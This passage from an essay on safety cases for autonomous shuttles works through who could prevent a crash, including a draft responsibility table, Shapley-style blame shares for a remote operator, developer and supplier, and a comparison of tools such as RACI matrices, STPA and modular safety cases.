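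Unannounced drills can provide an estimate of how often operators would stop the shuttle in time after an alert. If they did so in 46 of 50 drills, investigators could reasonably conclude that an alert would probably have saved the man. Nobody could collect that evidence fairly after the crash, because every operator would be on guard.

### A draft page for the shuttle

One extra page could cover most of this. The entries below are hypothetical.

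| Safeguard | Who must act | What they can know | Can they prevent the harm? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking for people | Developer (detector) and supplier (monitor) | Test results, if each shares its own | Only together, because hard braking needs both components | Track tests with each component failing in turn |
| Remote stop | Operator on shift | One of 25 screens, with an alert only if the detector finds the person | Child stepping out: no. Person lying 150 metres ahead: about one time in five | Unannounced drills; records of connection delays |
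| Clean laser scanner | Depot technician | Result of a daily check against a test target | Yes, if the technician may keep a shuttle in the depot | Cleaning log; written authority to withdraw a shuttle |
| No vehicles parked on the station road | Town's parking wardens | Reports from passing shuttles | Until 18:00 only | Staff rota; record of towing times |
| Suspending the service in dense fog | Duty manager at the operating company | Visibility readings from the twelve streets | Yes | Suspension drill |

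An authority that reads this page should not count the remote stop as protection against collisions, and the rest of the safety case would have to be good enough without it. The button could stay, since it has other uses.

The authority should also question the braking design, in which either component alone can disable hard braking. Letting either one trigger the brakes would remove that weakness but bring back some of the needless stops for plastic bags.

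Every party named on the page should sign its own row, because the wardens, for example, can't be relied on to carry out a duty they have never heard of. The operating company would also have to update the page when it changes the number of shuttles per operator, because that would change the answer in the fourth column.

### The operator who could never react

A company could use responsibility calculations to shift blame onto an operator if the analysis doesn't ask whether the operator could have prevented the accident. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h. A working shuttle would stop in 6 metres, but the detector and the monitor both fail. The shuttle reaches the child in 2.7 seconds, but an operator needs at least three seconds to notice and press the stop button.

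If the service has no remote operator, only the developer and the supplier together could have prevented the crash, so each has a Shapley share of 1/2. The operating company then hires someone to watch the screens. The equation from the previous section states that the shuttle crashes only if the operator does not stop it and the automatic braking fails, but it doesn't account for how much time the operator has to react. On paper, the operator could therefore have prevented the crash alone, and the shares become 2/3 for the operator and 1/6 each for the developer and supplier. The operator has become a moral crumple zone, because the developer and supplier's combined share has fallen from 1 to 1/3 although the child was in as much danger as before.

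The strategic definition of Baier and colleagues blocks this because it counts only groups that could still have ensured that the outcome didn't happen. A party gets a share above zero only if it belongs to such a group and the group would fail without it. No command from the operator could have arrived in time, so adding the operator to a group never changes what the group can prevent. The operator's share is therefore zero, and each company's share returns to 1/2.

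That condition is all or nothing, which works for the case of the child but not for that of the collapsed man, whom the operator had about a one-in-five chance of saving. Including the probability in the calculation, as Mu and Najib do, lets responsibility vary by degree. If the operator could have prevented the crash with probability p, the operator's share is 2p/3, and the developer and the supplier each have 1/2 − p/3.

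| Operator's chance of preventing the crash | Operator | Developer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator in the model | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Assumed certain (p = 1) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| One in five (p = 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| None (p = 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As in the blank-screen case, the model must also require the service to keep running. An operating company could still exploit the ability condition by giving operators so many screens that they are never able to help. Including the company as a party, with adequate staffing as one of its options, prevents this. If adequate staffing would certainly have saved the man, the company takes the 2/3 assigned to the operator in the first calculation.

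### Objections

Rival definitions of a party's share of responsibility give different answers, and no authority has a good reason to write one of them into law. This is a strong objection to putting shares in a certification file, where they would look more exact than they are. The objection is much weaker against the draft page, which covers whether a named party could prevent a particular harm in time. People who disagree about how to divide blame can still agree on whether the time needed to act is longer than the time available.

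The results also depend on who draws the model. A developer could leave out the operator's reliance on alerts, or split one company into two. Drawing the model before the service opens reduces this risk somewhat, because nobody yet knows which crash it will be used to explain. But the developer still knows which assumptions generally favour its own side. An independent assessor should therefore change the doubtful assumptions one at a time and report which conclusions still hold.

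Mu and Najib prove that the memory their method needs grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but the running time may still grow exponentially, which matters for large systems. A model as small as the draft page avoids this problem but may leave out what actually goes wrong.

Courts use concepts such as breach of duty and foreseeability, which a Shapley share does not measure. Yazdanpanah and colleagues still want automated tools to help decide liability, because judging every crash by hand would take too much time and expertise. That goes too far for a case in which a child was injured. A model can help a court with the narrower question of who could have prevented the crash, but the judge should decide fault.

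The York group, which includes lawyers, expects courts to use the safety case to examine how a risk materialised. The draft page could then protect an operator, because the company could hardly blame someone its own file described as unable to help. For the same reason, companies may resist signing the page or fill it with vague wording. An authority could reject any row that lacks a name, a time limit or a test result.

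A page can also be complete even when the people it names are not doing their jobs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters to argue that documentation is necessary for a working safety process but does not show that the process works. The evidence column partly addresses this problem if an inspector visits the depot and asks a technician to withdraw a shuttle.

### Simpler tools

Many organisations already use a responsibility matrix, often called RACI, which records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Ryan and colleagues consider it too coarse for AI because it assigns high-level tasks, such as preparing the safety case, and cannot represent the supply chain behind a learned component. A more basic weakness is that it records who must act but not whether they can. For example, it could list the wardens as responsible for the station road at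 all hours. Adding columns for time and information would fix much of this and bring the matrix close to the draft page.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the hazard-finding method described earlier, starts from a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. An analyst who drew the control room would see that the operator's alert comes from the same detector whose failures the operator is supposed to catch. By asking what happens if the stop command arrives too late, the analyst would also find the three-second problem without calculating any shares.

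*ACCESS* (2024) describes modular safety cases, which can help reviewers find gaps between suppliers. Each subsystem's module lists its public claims and the public assumptions that other subsystems must satisfy. If the monitor's supplier assumes the scanner is clean, a reviewer can check whether another module includes that claim.

| Tool | What it could find for the shuttle | What it could miss |
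|---|---|---|
| Responsibility matrix | Nobody has the task of cleaning the scanner | The wardens cannot do their task after 18:00 |
| York's diagrams and guidewords | The operator is overloaded | How much each failure contributed |
| STPA control structure | The operator gets no alert when the detector fails | Limits on legal powers or working hours, unless the analyst draws them in |
| Modular safety case | No module promises the clean scanner that the monitor needs | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
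| Formal model | Which groups could prevent the crash, and which members they need | Anything left out of the equations |

An authority should first ask for the tools that take less work. A matrix with the two extra columns is enough for the scanner, the wardens and the fog, where one party acts or fails to act. A formal model is worth the effort where safeguards overlap, as they do for braking, because the effect of one failure depends on the others. A formal model can also replace a long argument about the remote operator with a single number, the chance of stopping the shuttle in time, which the operating company can measure and the authority can check.
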